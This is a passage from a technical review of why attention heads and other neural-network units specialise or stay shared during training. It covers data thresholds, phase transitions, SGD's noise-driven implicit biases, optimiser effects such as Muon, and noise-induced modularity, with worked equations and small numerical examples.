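
The overall score therefore measures how well the best generalist head does, although most of BERT's syntactic heads are specialists. Scores for individual relations are more informative, but the same head can be the best at several of them. In Clark and colleagues' results, one head scored highest on four of the 14 relations listed, including those for adjectives and auxiliary verbs.

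### The same heads during training

Researchers already knew that these heads appear suddenly during training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) trained twelve-layer BERT models and saw the attachment score jump during a steep drop in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The models' accuracy on a grammar test improved soon afterwards.

To test whether the heads mattered, Chen and colleagues added a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. With the penalty applied throughout, the loss after 100,000 steps was 2.02, compared with 1.77 without it, and accuracy on the grammar test was 67% instead of 74%. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps lowered the loss slightly, to 1.75. But when they kept it for much longer before removing it, the attachment score never jumped, and the loss stayed higher than in ordinary training.

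The late removal is evidence that specialisation has a dynamical cause, one that depends on the path of training. The data and the final objective were the same as in ordinary training, yet the model did not develop the usual syntactic heads. A statistical cause depends on which arrangement of heads minimises the loss for a given dataset. Both causes can act together. With enough data, the arrangement with the lowest loss may include syntactic heads, but an unusual training history can keep the model from developing them.

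### Three phases

To isolate the statistical cause, Catteau and colleagues use the single-location model of Sagitova and colleagues, in which one token per sequence contains a signal and the heads have to find it. Sagitova and colleagues trained it on new sequences at every step. Catteau and colleagues instead take *N* fixed sequences and look for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2D}\,\|y_\mu-f_K(X_\mu)\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|K\|^2.$$

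Here *K* contains one vector per head, $y_\mu$ is the correct token, $f_K(X_\mu)$ is the model's output, *D* is the number of dimensions, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. In the analysis, *N* and *D* grow together at a fixed ratio α = *N*/*D*. Each head has *D* weights, so α is the number of sequences per weight in a head. With 2,000 dimensions, for example, α = 3 means 6,000 sequences.

In this limit, a small set of equations determines how strongly each head aligns with each feature and how similar the heads are. At certain values of α, the solution abruptly changes character and the test error has a kink. Physicists call this a phase transition. Language-model researchers use the term more loosely. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), for example, applies it to the rapid appearance of syntactic and induction heads early in training.

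The simplest case has two heads and two features. The first feature is the same in every sequence, while the second has a random sign. There are three phases:

| Phase | Alignment with the constant feature | Alignment with the flipping feature | Distance between the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical heads | Equal | None | Zero |
| Heads that differ only by noise | Equal | None | Positive |
| Specialised heads | Equal | Opposite signs | Positive |

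With little data and a strong enough penalty, the heads are identical at the minimum. They start with different random weights, so training removes their differences. With enough data, each head aligns with one sign of the flipping feature, and the test error falls.

The middle phase occurs only when the penalty is weak, and is the earlier example of heads that are differentiated but not specialised. In any finite sample, some directions unrelated to the features help to pick out the right token by chance, and the heads can reduce the training loss by fitting different chance patterns. The two heads are equally aligned with the constant feature and not at all with the flipping one, so neither has learned a part of the task that the other lacks.

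Fitting noise also delays specialisation. For some dataset sizes, a moderate penalty leads to specialised heads, while a weaker one leads to heads that differ only by noise, a phase that Catteau and colleagues compare to a "memorization" solution in networks without attention. Theorists have long studied data thresholds in such networks. *The committee machine* (2018) describes a critical ratio of samples to dimensions at which neurons specialise, and *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) extends the theory to a broader class of networks.

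### Stronger features need less data

When features differ in strength, the heads recover them one after another as the dataset grows. Catteau and colleagues tested this with four heads and two features whose weights had mean zero and variances of 5 and 4. With very little data, the heads recovered neither feature, and the test error at first rose as the model fitted noise. Above one threshold of dataset size they recovered the stronger feature, and above a second they recovered the weaker one too.

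For comparison, Catteau and colleagues calculated how much data the best possible method would need. It can detect a feature of variance ν once α exceeds 1/ν². In 4,000 dimensions, this means more than 160 sequences for the stronger feature and more than 250 for the weaker one. The attention model needs more data, so for some dataset sizes the best possible method could detect a feature that the heads at the minimum do not detect.

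Catteau and colleagues call the cascade a statistical form of simplicity bias because it comes from the minimum of the loss, not from the order in which the model learns things during training. They saw a similar cascade in the earlier task with three groups of past tokens, but there they measured predictions rather than heads. The BERT results look different, since the four grammatical relations appeared together. Rarer relations might need more data.

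Their definition of specialisation is also fairly broad, since it requires the heads to align differently with the features but doesn't require each head to handle only one. In online training of the same model, softmax heads learned mixtures of features, and the heads in this cascade may have learned mixtures too.

### The link between data and training time

The amount of data needed for the first feature and the time needed to learn it in online training depend on the same property of the loss. Let *m* be the heads' alignment with the strongest feature, in the combination that lowers the loss fastest. Close to *m* = 0, the expected loss on new data is approximately

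$$E_0-\tfrac12 Cm^2,$$

where *C* measures how sharply the loss curves downward.

With a fixed dataset and a strong penalty, dividing the training objective by *D* gives approximately

$$\alpha E_0+\tfrac12(\lambda-\alpha C)\,m^2.$$

If α*C* is less than λ, any alignment raises the objective, so the best value is *m* = 0. Alignment lowers the objective once α*C* exceeds λ, so the critical amount of data is α = λ/*C*.

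In online training without a penalty, *m* grows exponentially at rate *C*, so by the earlier formula it becomes substantial after a time τ of about $\tfrac1C\log(\sqrt D/\eta)$, where η is the initial size of the weights. Dividing out the penalty and the logarithm gives the same number in both cases:

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{critical}}}{\lambda}=\frac{\tau}{\log(\sqrt D/\eta)}=\frac1C.$$

Suppose *C* = 0.1, λ = 3, *D* = 5,000 and η = 0.001. The heads then need α = 30, or 150,000 sequences, and the online training time is about 112. Doubling *C* would halve both the number of sequences and the training time.

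The equality is exact only in the limit of a very strong penalty, proportionally more data and very small starting weights, and it covers only the first feature. In a simulation with λ = 3 and 5,000 dimensions, specialisation still occurred close to the predicted values in both settings. Online training adds data at every step, so a sudden change during training can reflect a statistical threshold. Catteau and colleagues say that other sudden changes may be purely dynamical.

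### Specialisation without gradient noise

Catteau and colleagues tested their predictions with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses earlier gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss. They computed every gradient on the full dataset, so there was no batch noise. They started the heads from random weights, with any chance alignment with the features removed. Across ten runs per setting, the trained heads matched the predicted minima.

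Beyond the threshold, specialised heads have a lower loss than identical ones in this model, so specialisation is a property of the loss minimum rather than an implicit bias. The heads reach that minimum without the randomness of SGD. The earlier examples blended two specialised heads without changing the loss, but this model's heads have no trainable output-value parts, so the same method can't show what SGD would do at equal loss here.

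Training with SGD could still reveal a bias below the threshold, where the heads are identical at the minimum of the loss. If SGD regularly produced specialised heads there, the loss could not explain them. The simulations on fixed datasets showed no sign of this, but they used only L-BFGS.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied a single head that learns to copy the previous token. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable given the data and a preference for small weights, regardless of how training might reach it. With softmax, the most probable pattern is equal attention to all positions until there are about 300 training sequences, when it switches abruptly to copying. Models trained with Adam and models drawn by a random sampling method both changed at about the predicted point.

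Without softmax, the copying pattern developed gradually as the dataset grew. Some of these models can settle in a local minimum, so Lavie and colleagues reported only the runs that reached the global minimum. All the softmax runs reached it. The study used a single head, so it can't show how heads divide the work, but it supports the idea that the amount of data can determine whether a head acquires a function at all.

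### How far the evidence goes

The equations for the three phases come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that analyses many copies of the model trained on the same data. Catteau and colleagues assume replica symmetry, which means that every pair of copies is equally similar. Mathematicians have proved that this assumption gives the right answer for many problems whose loss has a single valley, but the loss here can have several. The simulations support the assumption in the cases tested. It needs the most scrutiny when the penalty is weak, which is also when the noise-fitting phase occurs.

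The link to BERT is less direct because Catteau and colleagues used early stopping, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on validation data, rather than training to a minimum of a fixed objective. Models overfit small datasets sooner, so the checkpoints chosen for those datasets may also have had less training. The longer runs make it less likely that this explains the missing syntactic heads, because the attachment score did not jump later when there was too little data.

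Early stopping also makes the critical dataset size depend on the learning rate, which should not happen if that size is a property of the minimum alone. Syntactic heads did emerge at all four learning rates tested, from half to four times the usual rate, but each setting had only two runs. Experiments on finite models also cannot prove that a sharp rise is a true phase transition.

Catteau and colleagues suggest training BERT to convergence with an explicit penalty and varying the training procedure. If procedures that reach similar minima need the same amount of data to develop syntactic heads, that would be evidence for a statistical cause.

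## What does the randomness of SGD add?

Most of the theory so far describes gradient flow. Unlike gradient flow, SGD takes finite steps and uses noisy gradients, both of which can move the weights between solutions of equal loss. This movement is fairly well understood in small linear networks. It does not generally lead to modular heads, and simple calculations suggest it can favour separate heads in one task and shared heads in another.

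### An extra term in the effective loss

Suppose the loss has gradient *g* and second-derivative matrix *H* at the current weights θ. After a time η, gradient flow reaches approximately

$$\theta-\eta g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}Hg,$$

because the gradient changes along the way. One step of gradient descent reaches θ − η*g*. The difference disappears, up to terms of order η³, if gradient flow follows a slightly different loss:

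$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2.$$

The added term has gradient η*Hg*/2, so over a time η it shifts the weights by −η²*Hg*/2 and cancels the difference. For example, with the loss θ²/2, a starting value of 1 and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent reaches 0.9. Gradient flow reaches 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the modified one.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, apply this correction to each random batch and average the result. With *B* independent examples per batch and ℓ for the loss on one example, the added term becomes

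$$S=\frac{\eta}{4}\left(\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac1B\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell-\nabla L\|^2\right).$$

This entropic term has two parts. Full-batch gradient descent already has the first. The second comes from SGD's noise, and it grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size.

At a minimum of the loss, the first part is zero. The second part remains if the gradients from individual examples still differ, as they do in language modelling, where no model can predict every next word. If a model fits every example exactly, both parts are zero, so the entropic term is the same for all such solutions, although noise may still have affected which one training reached.

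### Many ways to compute the identity

*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropic term to predict which of many equivalent solutions SGD reaches. The network has two linear layers with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The correct output is the input itself, but the training labels contain random noise. Setting all the weights to zero solves the task, because the residual connections then pass the input through unchanged. The network can also solve it by stretching the input in the first layer and undoing the stretch in the second.

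In one dimension, the two layers multiply their inputs by *a* and *b*, where each factor is 1 plus a trainable weight. Every pair with *ab* = 1 minimises the expected loss. For an input *x* and label noise ε, the gradients at such a solution are −2ε*bx* and −2ε*ax*. If *x* and ε both have variance 1, the expected squared gradient is

$$4(a^2+b^2)=4\left(a^2+\frac{1}{a^2}\right).$$

This equals 17 for the pair (2, ½) and is smallest, at 8, for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the experiments, SGD quickly reached the curve *ab* = 1 and then drifted slowly along it to one of these two points. Gradient flow would have stopped where it first reached the curve.

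The update rule explains the drift. If *r* is the prediction error on the current example and *u* = 2η*rx*, one step changes *a* to *a* + *ub* and *b* to *b* + *ua*. Therefore

$$a^2-b^2\;\longrightarrow\;(1-u^2)(a^2-b^2).$$

Gradient flow keeps *a*² − *b*² constant, but every finite step shrinks it, whatever the sign of the error. With η = 0.01 and one example per batch, the difference shrinks by about 0.04% per step on the curve, so it halves in about 1,700 steps.

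Arditi and colleagues then used 16 dimensions. When the noise was equally strong in all of them, the first layer learned approximately a rotation or reflection, which the second layer reversed. Uneven noise gave a more specific pattern. If the first layer stretches a direction by *a* and the noise in that direction has variance λ, the entropic term is proportional to

$$a^2+\frac{\lambda}{a^2}.$$

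The first part comes from the second layer's gradients, which grow with the size of that layer's input. The other part comes from the first layer's gradients, which carry the noise back through the second layer. The sum is smallest at *a* = λ^(1/4), which is the fourth-root law. A direction with 16 times the noise variance of another is therefore stretched twice as much.

SGD followed this law closely. Across nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, the average relative error in the matrix describing the first layer's stretching ranged from 0.5% to 4.8%. The error would have been 58.5% for the zero-weight solution. In deeper networks, only the first and last layers depended on the unevenness of the noise, as predicted.

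Weight decay pulls the network towards the zero-weight solution, in which every stretch is 1. When the noise is uneven, the entropic term pulls it away from that solution, so the network ends up in between. For a direction with noise variance 4, the fourth-root law gives a stretch of 1.41. Adding weight decay with the same coefficient as the entropic term lowers the predicted stretch to 1.31. Weight decay of any finite strength leaves some noise-dependent stretch.

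These experiments are good evidence that SGD can favour one solution over others of equal loss, and that the noise in the data can determine which one. The theory identifies the minimum of the entropic loss but does not prove that SGD reaches it, and in some cases it doesn't. When the inputs varied more in some directions than in others, and those directions were at 45 degrees to the main noise directions, the learned weights differed noticeably from the prediction. A smaller learning rate did not remove the difference.

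Uneven noise also complicates the common claim that SGD prefers flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly. Ziyin and colleagues solved a two-layer linear network and found that SGD's preferred solution is the flattest one when the label noise is even, but can be arbitrarily sharp when it is uneven. With two outputs, equal signals and noise variances of 1 and 0.01, their formula gives a total sharpness of 18.7, compared with 8 for the flattest solution. They point out that the noise in language is very uneven, since some words are much easier to predict than others.

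### Factored weights and idle branches

The outcome changes if each weight matrix *W* in the identity network is a product *AB* of two trainable matrices. The network can compute the same functions as before, but the gradient for each factor now contains the other factor. If *A* and *B* are both zero, the gradient noise is zero too. Arditi and colleagues prove that this is the only minimum of the entropic term among the solutions that compute the identity.

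They tested this prediction without weight decay, starting both versions from the same nonzero products. The noise was equally strong in all directions. The table shows how much the learned branches added to the residual connections after 800,000 steps, as a share of the input's size and summed over the two layers.

| Network | One matrix per branch | Factored matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.91 | 0.002 |
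| With ReLU units | 0.87 | 0.003 |

Attention heads have a similar structure. Their outputs feed into a residual connection, and their query-key and output-value parts are each a product of two matrices. This suggests that noise could shut down a head that the task does not need. However, Arditi and colleagues did not test attention, and a head that has shut down is redundant rather than specialised. If the task needs a head, shrinking that head to zero would raise the loss unless another head replaced it.

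Ziyin and colleagues tested a very simple self-attention network. Their theory predicts that SGD without weight decay balances the gradient noise of two matrices that appear only as a product, such as the query and key matrices of a head. The imbalance approached zero during training, and it tracked the entropic term more closely than the loss. But this balance is within one head, and it can change without affecting what the head does.

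### Noise that makes units identical

Noise can also make separate units more alike. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it has entered them. In one set, all the incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron are zero. In another, two neurons in the same layer have identical weights and, like identical attention heads, stay identical.

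Near such a set, the noise in the gap between two units shrinks along with the gap, so the gap can shrink in a typical run even while the average across runs grows. Suppose each step either increases the gap by 50% or reduces it by 40%, with equal probability. The average gap grows by 5% per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the gap by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after ten of each it has fallen to 35% of its original size. The average grows because a few runs have very large gaps.

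In continuous time, if the loss alone makes the gap grow at rate *c*, and the noise has size ζ relative to the gap, the logarithm of the gap changes on average at the rate

$$c-\frac{\zeta^2}{2}.$$

If this is negative, the units tend to become identical even though separating them would lower the loss, which Chen and colleagues call stochastic collapse. A higher learning rate strengthens the noise, and in their continuous-time model a larger batch weakens it.

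In the solvable models where heads separate because the loss curves downward, strong noise of this kind could therefore delay or prevent the separation. But noise also helps heads separate by supplying some of the small initial differences that the loss amplifies. Which effect is larger would depend on how much separating the heads lowers the loss. Chen and colleagues left transformers out of their analysis for simplicity, but they expect much of the theory to apply to them.

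The evidence comes from two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct, active neurons. Changing the batch size had more complicated effects, so the simple theory does not fully explain these networks.

Longer training at a high learning rate also reduced the number of distinct neurons, even after the training loss had stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate later gave better accuracy on new images. Chen and colleagues explain this with a linear network in which noise keeps weak components close to zero, so the network learns mainly the stronger, more reliable ones. A simpler network can therefore generalise better, but here the simplicity comes from duplicate and inactive neurons rather than a clearer division of labour.

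### A smaller effective starting size

In diagonal linear networks, where each weight is a difference of squares $a^2-b^2$, the noise in SGD makes the solution sparser. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) proved this for a continuous-time model of SGD. If the learning rate is small enough, then with high probability training reaches the solution that gradient flow would have reached from smaller starting weights.

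The reason is similar to the drift in the identity task. An SGD step multiplies *a* by 1 − *u* and *b* by 1 + *u*, where *u* is proportional to the learning rate, the error and the input. Their product changes by

$$ab\;\longrightarrow\;(1-u^2)\,ab.$$

*ab* stays at its starting value of α² under gradient flow but shrinks under SGD, as if training had started from a smaller α. Full-batch gradient descent also shrinks *ab*, but less, because it averages *u* over the examples before squaring it.

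Pesme and colleagues give the effective starting value as

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}=\alpha\exp\left(-2\eta h\int_0^\infty L(t)\,dt\right),$$

where *h* is the mean square of the corresponding input and *L* is a quarter of the mean squared error. The longer the loss stays high, the larger the integral and the stronger the preference for sparse solutions. If the exponent is −2.3, for example, the effective starting value is a tenth of the real one.

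One experiment used 40 training examples and 100 weights, only five of which were nonzero in the correct solution. SGD generalised better than gradient descent from the same starting weights. When gradient descent instead started from the effective starting values calculated for SGD, it reached nearly the same solution as SGD.

In this model, SGD can select between solutions that fit every example exactly, even though the entropic term is zero at those solutions. The noise disappears at the end of training, but by then it has changed which solution training approaches. SGD's noise moves the weights only in directions that the training inputs allow, and Pesme and colleagues note that their result would fail if the noise were equally strong in all directions.

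Adding noise to the labels strengthens the effect, as long as training still converges. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) extends the analysis of label noise to a more realistic linear network with two trainable layers and also finds sparser solutions. According to the research reviewed in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), a larger learning rate can improve SGD in sparse regression while making gradient descent, which lacks SGD's randomness, worse.

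### One function shared by several heads

We can apply the same reasoning to heads that together supply a single number, as in the earlier examples of growth from small weights. This scalar model is an illustration, not a result about trained transformers. Let head *i* contribute $c_i\ge0$, and suppose the loss is lowest when the contributions add up to 1. Suppose also that the labels are noisy, so the gradients of individual examples do not vanish at the minimum.

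If each head's contribution is a product of two weights, $c_i=u_iv_i$, the weight decay penalty for a head is $u_i^2+v_i^2$. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the entropic term is proportional to the same sum. For a given $c_i$, this sum is smallest when the two weights are equal, where it is $2c_i$. These minimums add up to 2 over all heads however the contributions are split, so neither weight decay nor the entropic term then depends on the split.

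Now let each contribution be a product of three weights, $c_i=u_iv_iw_i$. The costs are

$$u_i^2+v_i^2+w_i^2\quad\text{for weight decay},\qquad (v_iw_i)^2+(u_iw_i)^2+(u_iv_i)^2\quad\text{for the entropic term}.$$

Both are again lowest when the weights within a head are equal, and the minimum values are $3c_i^{2/3}$ and $3c_i^{4/3}$. Two equal heads contribute ½ each, so their total costs are

$$2\times3\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{2/3}\approx3.78\quad\text{and}\quad 2\times3\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{4/3}\approx2.38.$$

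| Split of the function | Two weights per head, either cost | Three weights, weight decay | Three weights, entropic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Two equal heads | 2 | 3.78 | 2.38 |
| Four equal heads | 2 | 4.76 | 1.89 |

With three weights, weight decay favours having one head do everything. The entropic term favours spreading the function over as many heads as possible, because the gradients of a large product are disproportionately noisy. Before adding the two columns, we need to multiply each by its own coefficient. If the inputs have variance 1 and the label noise has variance σ², the entropic column's coefficient is ησ²/*B*. The total is then lower for one head than for two equal heads if the weight decay coefficient is more than about 0.79ησ²/*B*.

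The updates are consistent with this comparison. With two equal weights per head, each batch multiplies the weights of all heads by the same factor, so an 80/20 split stays 80/20. With three equal weights, gradient flow preserves the difference between the reciprocals of two heads' weights, but noisy steps gradually shrink that difference.

The noise can take much longer to even out the heads' contributions than the model takes to learn the function. Suppose the heads start with weights of 0.02 and 0.01, and training uses η = 0.01, one example per batch and label noise of variance 1. The model learns the function in about 2,500 steps, and the first head does nearly all of the computation. By this approximation, the noise then takes roughly 140,000 steps to even out the contributions. A model could therefore finish training with one dominant head even though the entropic term favours sharing.

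### Two functions, separate or blended

Sharing one function among heads differs from dividing two functions between them. The earlier example with two attention patterns and two maps lets us compare separate heads with blended ones. As another illustration, we hold the attention patterns fixed and count only the output-value weights. Each separate head attends to its own token, while the blended heads split their attention between the two tokens, 75/25 in one head and 25/75 in the other. The tokens are independent, and the label noise is equally strong in all directions.

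In this setting, the entropic penalty on a head is its weight decay penalty multiplied by the sum of its squared attention weights. That sum is 1 for a head that attends to one token. It is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 for a blended head, because averaging independent tokens gives a smaller input. Blending doubles the weight decay penalty if the two maps are unrelated and have rank one and size one, as calculated earlier, and leaves it unchanged if they are the same map.

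| Maps | Heads | Weight decay | Entropic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Separate | 4 | 4 |
| Unrelated | Blended | 8 | 5 |
| Identical | Separate | 4 | 4 |
| Identical | Blended | 4 | 2.5 |

The noise therefore favours separate heads when the maps have nothing in common and blended heads when they are identical. One way to test this is to start SGD at a blended solution with noisy labels. It should drift toward separate heads if the maps are unrelated, but not if they are identical. Trainable attention patterns and unevenly distributed tokens could change this result, so the calculation should not be taken as a prediction for language models.

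I think these examples show that SGD noise does not favour modular heads in general. It favours solutions with less gradient noise, which are modular only in some tasks.

### Adam, Muon and the division between heads

Developers train transformers with Adam far more often than with plain SGD. Adam gives each weight its own step size, based on that weight's recent gradients. Ziyin and colleagues show that fixed individual step sizes change the entropic term. With a single learning rate, swapping two heads does not change the entropic term, but with unequal step sizes it may. Adam still gives identical step sizes to identical heads with identical histories, so it cannot separate them and can only affect what happens once they differ.

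Adam may also tend to reach different solutions from SGD when several fit equally well. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) studies diagonal networks with label noise and argues that Adam should recover sparse solutions more efficiently than SGD. But those networks have no attention heads, and the earlier experiments by Yüksel and colleagues suggest that the choice between SGD and AdamW does not always have a large effect on how heads separate.

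Muon could affect heads more directly. It replaces the update to a weight matrix with one whose nonzero singular values are all about 1, so strong and weak directions change at the same rate. Developers can apply this step to each head separately or to the stacked matrices of all heads. Stacking makes each head's update depend on the gradients of the others.

Suppose two heads have one query vector each, with gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). If Muon treats the heads separately, their update directions remain nearly the same. If it treats them as one matrix, the update directions become

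$$(0.71,\,0.71)\quad\text{and}\quad(0.71,\,-0.71),$$

which are at right angles. In this idealised case, a small difference between the gradients becomes as important as everything the heads have in common. This could make heads differentiate quickly, whether or not the difference serves the task.

*When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several such groupings in GPT-2 Small. Treating each head separately lowered the loss faster at first, but treating all heads together gave a slightly lower final loss, 3.2780 compared with 3.2799. Using random groups of six heads for the query and key matrices gave the best result, 3.2722. The study measured loss, not specialisation, so we don't know whether the groupings changed how the heads specialised.

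*To Use or not to Use Muon* compares how small softmax transformers use their attention heads when trained with SGD or Muon. The models had two heads in each of two layers and learned to continue sequences that cycle through the numbers 1 to 8 with a fixed skip. For example, a skip of 2 might give 1, 3, 5, 7. Training included skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with SGD relied more on one head and did well on the unseen skip of −2, while the model trained with Muon used its heads more equally and did poorly on that skip.

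So the optimiser can change how much each head contributes and what the model learns in general. But the SGD model is not a clear case of modularity, because its dominant head may have handled several skips through one shared rule. The proposed explanation, the difference in learning order described earlier, also does not depend on the randomness of the batches.

Two larger comparisons of Muon and Adam suggest that Muon spreads learning more evenly. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that the gradients for the query, key and value matrices are concentrated in fewer directions under AdamW than under Muon. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) traces Muon's faster training mainly to the output-value matrices and the feed-forward layers, and finds that Muon learns rare facts better. Neither paper shows what each head does, and a model could learn rare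 facts by giving them separate heads or by adding them to heads that already do other things.

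## Do other neural networks become modular by default?

Ordinary gradient training usually does not produce modules in networks without attention, even when a task has clearly separate parts. In some simple models, this happens because weights that serve many tasks learn faster than weights that serve one. Researchers can produce modules by adding a particular kind of noise to the network's units or by penalising connections. Large language models may be an exception, because different kinds of reasoning seem to depend on different neurons.

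### Distributed hidden layers

In *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, Bullinaria (2001) says it is well known that standard gradient descent spreads each task over the whole hidden layer (the units between input and output), so modules do not emerge spontaneously. The paper cites a 1995 study by Plaut among the evidence.

Tasks that share a unit can interfere with each other. If one task pushes the unit's incoming weight up by 0.3 and another pushes it down by 0.2, the weight rises by only 0.1, which suits neither task. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and Barto designed a network that reduces such conflicts. It contains several small "expert" networks and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes to a given input. An expert that contributes little to an input changes little when the network trains on it, so training on one task is less likely to disturb what the network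 has learned about another. According to Bullinaria, such systems seem to learn faster, forget less and generalise better.

The gate makes the experts compete, and an ordinary hidden layer has no such competition. But Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* that a modular design does not guarantee that the modules will specialise.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, discuss earlier work in which penalising connections between predefined groups of neurons made the groups structurally separate but did not reliably make them specialise. Rossigneux and Haroun instead made groups compete for images by adding one term to the training objective that favours using a single group per image and another that favours using all groups equally often. Images from related classes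 then went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. Because this specialisation came from an added objective, it is not evidence that gradient descent itself favours specialisation.

### Why shared pathways learn faster

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) explain why gradient descent may favour sharing. They study networks whose layers are linear, except that gates switch whole pathways on or off for each input.

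Suppose a network has two input channels and two output channels. Each of its four tasks is to take a signal from one input, apply the same transformation as the other tasks, and send the result to one output. Every signal passes through input weights, middle weights and output weights. The tasks can all share the middle weights, or each can have its own pathway. Both arrangements can solve all the tasks perfectly.

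If the weights start out suitably aligned with the data, a few numbers describe the whole of training. Let *a* be the strength of the input and output weights, *b* the strength of the middle weights, and *P* the number of tasks that share the middle weights. A pathway is correct when its total strength, $a^2b$, equals 1. In suitable units of time, gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{\sqrt P}{4}\,ab\,(1-a^2b),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\frac{P}{4}\,a^2(1-a^2b).$$

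With full sharing, *P* is 4 and the two coefficients are 1/2 and 1. With a separate pathway for each task, *P* is 1 and both coefficients are 1/4. The coefficients are larger with sharing because the middle weights receive gradients from all four tasks, and each set of input or output weights receives gradients from two. A dedicated pathway receives gradients from only one task.

If *a* and *b* both start at 0.1, the shared pathway reaches half the correct strength at about time 14. A dedicated pathway on its own would reach that point at about time 37, and would have only 0.4% of the correct strength at time 14. In a network with both, the shared pathway therefore removes most of the error before the dedicated ones have learned much. Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race.

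This is an implicit bias in the strict sense, since both arrangements can reach zero error and no penalty favours either. It does not depend on the randomness of SGD.

The bias depends on small starting weights. With large ones, the network is in the lazy regime, and each input channel keeps its own random representation. Saxe and colleagues found that networks fitted the trained tasks whatever the size of their starting weights, but only those with small ones could also handle input-output combinations they had not seen in training.

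The main benefit of sharing the middle weights is that the network can generalise to combinations of inputs and outputs it wasn't trained on. Once an input channel has learned to feed the shared weights and an output channel has learned to read from them, the two can work together without being trained as a pair. In simulations with ten inputs and ten outputs, training reliably produced the shared solution once it covered about 40% of the combinations. Saxe and colleagues saw a similar threshold with 10,000 tasks based on handwritten digits, each combining one of 100 changes to the image with one of 100 changes to the label.

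The shared middle weights are themselves a module, because they apply one transformation for every task while the gates handle the routing. Sharing is therefore not simply the opposite of modularity here. The race works against giving each task its own copy of the same module. Sharing would help much less if the tasks needed different transformations.

### Networks that learn their own gates

Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to ReLU networks, where training determines which inputs switch each unit on.

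In the main task, the network receives an item and one of three contexts and has to list the item's properties. Some properties apply in every context, and others in only one. Under full-batch gradient descent, one group of units became common to all contexts, and the other units formed three groups that were each active in two contexts. No unit was specific to a single context, whereas one modular solution would have a common group and a separate group for each context.

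Each of these overlapping groups contributes to the outputs for all three contexts, and the resulting errors cancel when the network adds the contributions together. Blended attention heads work in a similar way. Jarvis and colleagues argue that this arrangement learns faster than any other a network with one hidden layer could use for this task. They rule out most alternatives mathematically and compare the last two by simulation, where the alternative with one group per context learned more slowly.

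Adding contexts increased the sharing. In networks with up to five contexts, each group was active in all contexts but one. A second hidden layer didn't remove the overlap, although training then varied more between runs.

### Does the race apply to attention heads?

Part of the argument also applies to attention heads. Suppose that predicting prose and predicting computer code both require information about the previous token. One head could supply it for both types of text, or each type could have its own head. If the two types are equally common, a shared head gets gradients from twice as many examples as a head for one type. Early in training, when growth is roughly exponential, the shared head grows 100-fold in the time that a head for one type grows tenfold.

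In this case, the race leads to a specialised head that does one identifiable part of the computation for many kinds of text. The race favours sharing a head between tasks, but not splitting a task across several heads. It also doesn't remove duplicate heads, since two heads that both serve every type of text learn equally fast.

This account may fit the two induction heads that Wang and colleagues found, one of which developed later and mattered more for code. The first head may have learned what was useful for all text and the second what remained, although other explanations are possible.

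The argument is weaker when tasks need different attention patterns, because a head shared by all the tasks cannot match every pattern, and other heads have to correct its output. The race assumes a single transformation that suits every task, so it cannot show whether such a shared head would learn faster than separate ones.

The theory also doesn't cover gates that change during training, as attention patterns do. An attention pattern acts as a gate because it determines which positions can affect a head's output. The gates that Saxe and colleagues study are fixed, and those in Jarvis and colleagues' main task are constant from the start. In Yüksel and colleagues' task, where heads must learn their patterns, the shared first phase resembles a race, but the heads later separate.

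### Noise that grows with activity

Noise inside the units can make networks more modular. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Each output was a different nonlinear function of a single input. A network could solve this task with four separate channels, or by mixing the inputs and unmixing them later.

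During training, Qian and colleagues added random noise to the activity *h* of each unit, with variance

$$\sigma^2|h|^{\alpha}.$$

The trained networks mixed the inputs when there was no noise or when the noise had constant strength (α = 0). They developed four separate channels when the noise grew with activity, both for α = 1, which resembles the firing of real neurons, and for α = 2.

The effect of noise on the output depends on the unit's outgoing weights. In a network with one hidden layer, if $W_{kj}$ is the weight from unit *j* to output *k*, the noise adds an expected squared error of

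$$\sigma^2\sum_j |h_j|^{\alpha}\sum_k W_{kj}^2.$$

For α = 0, this is weight decay on the outgoing weights. For larger α, it penalises units that are both active and influential.

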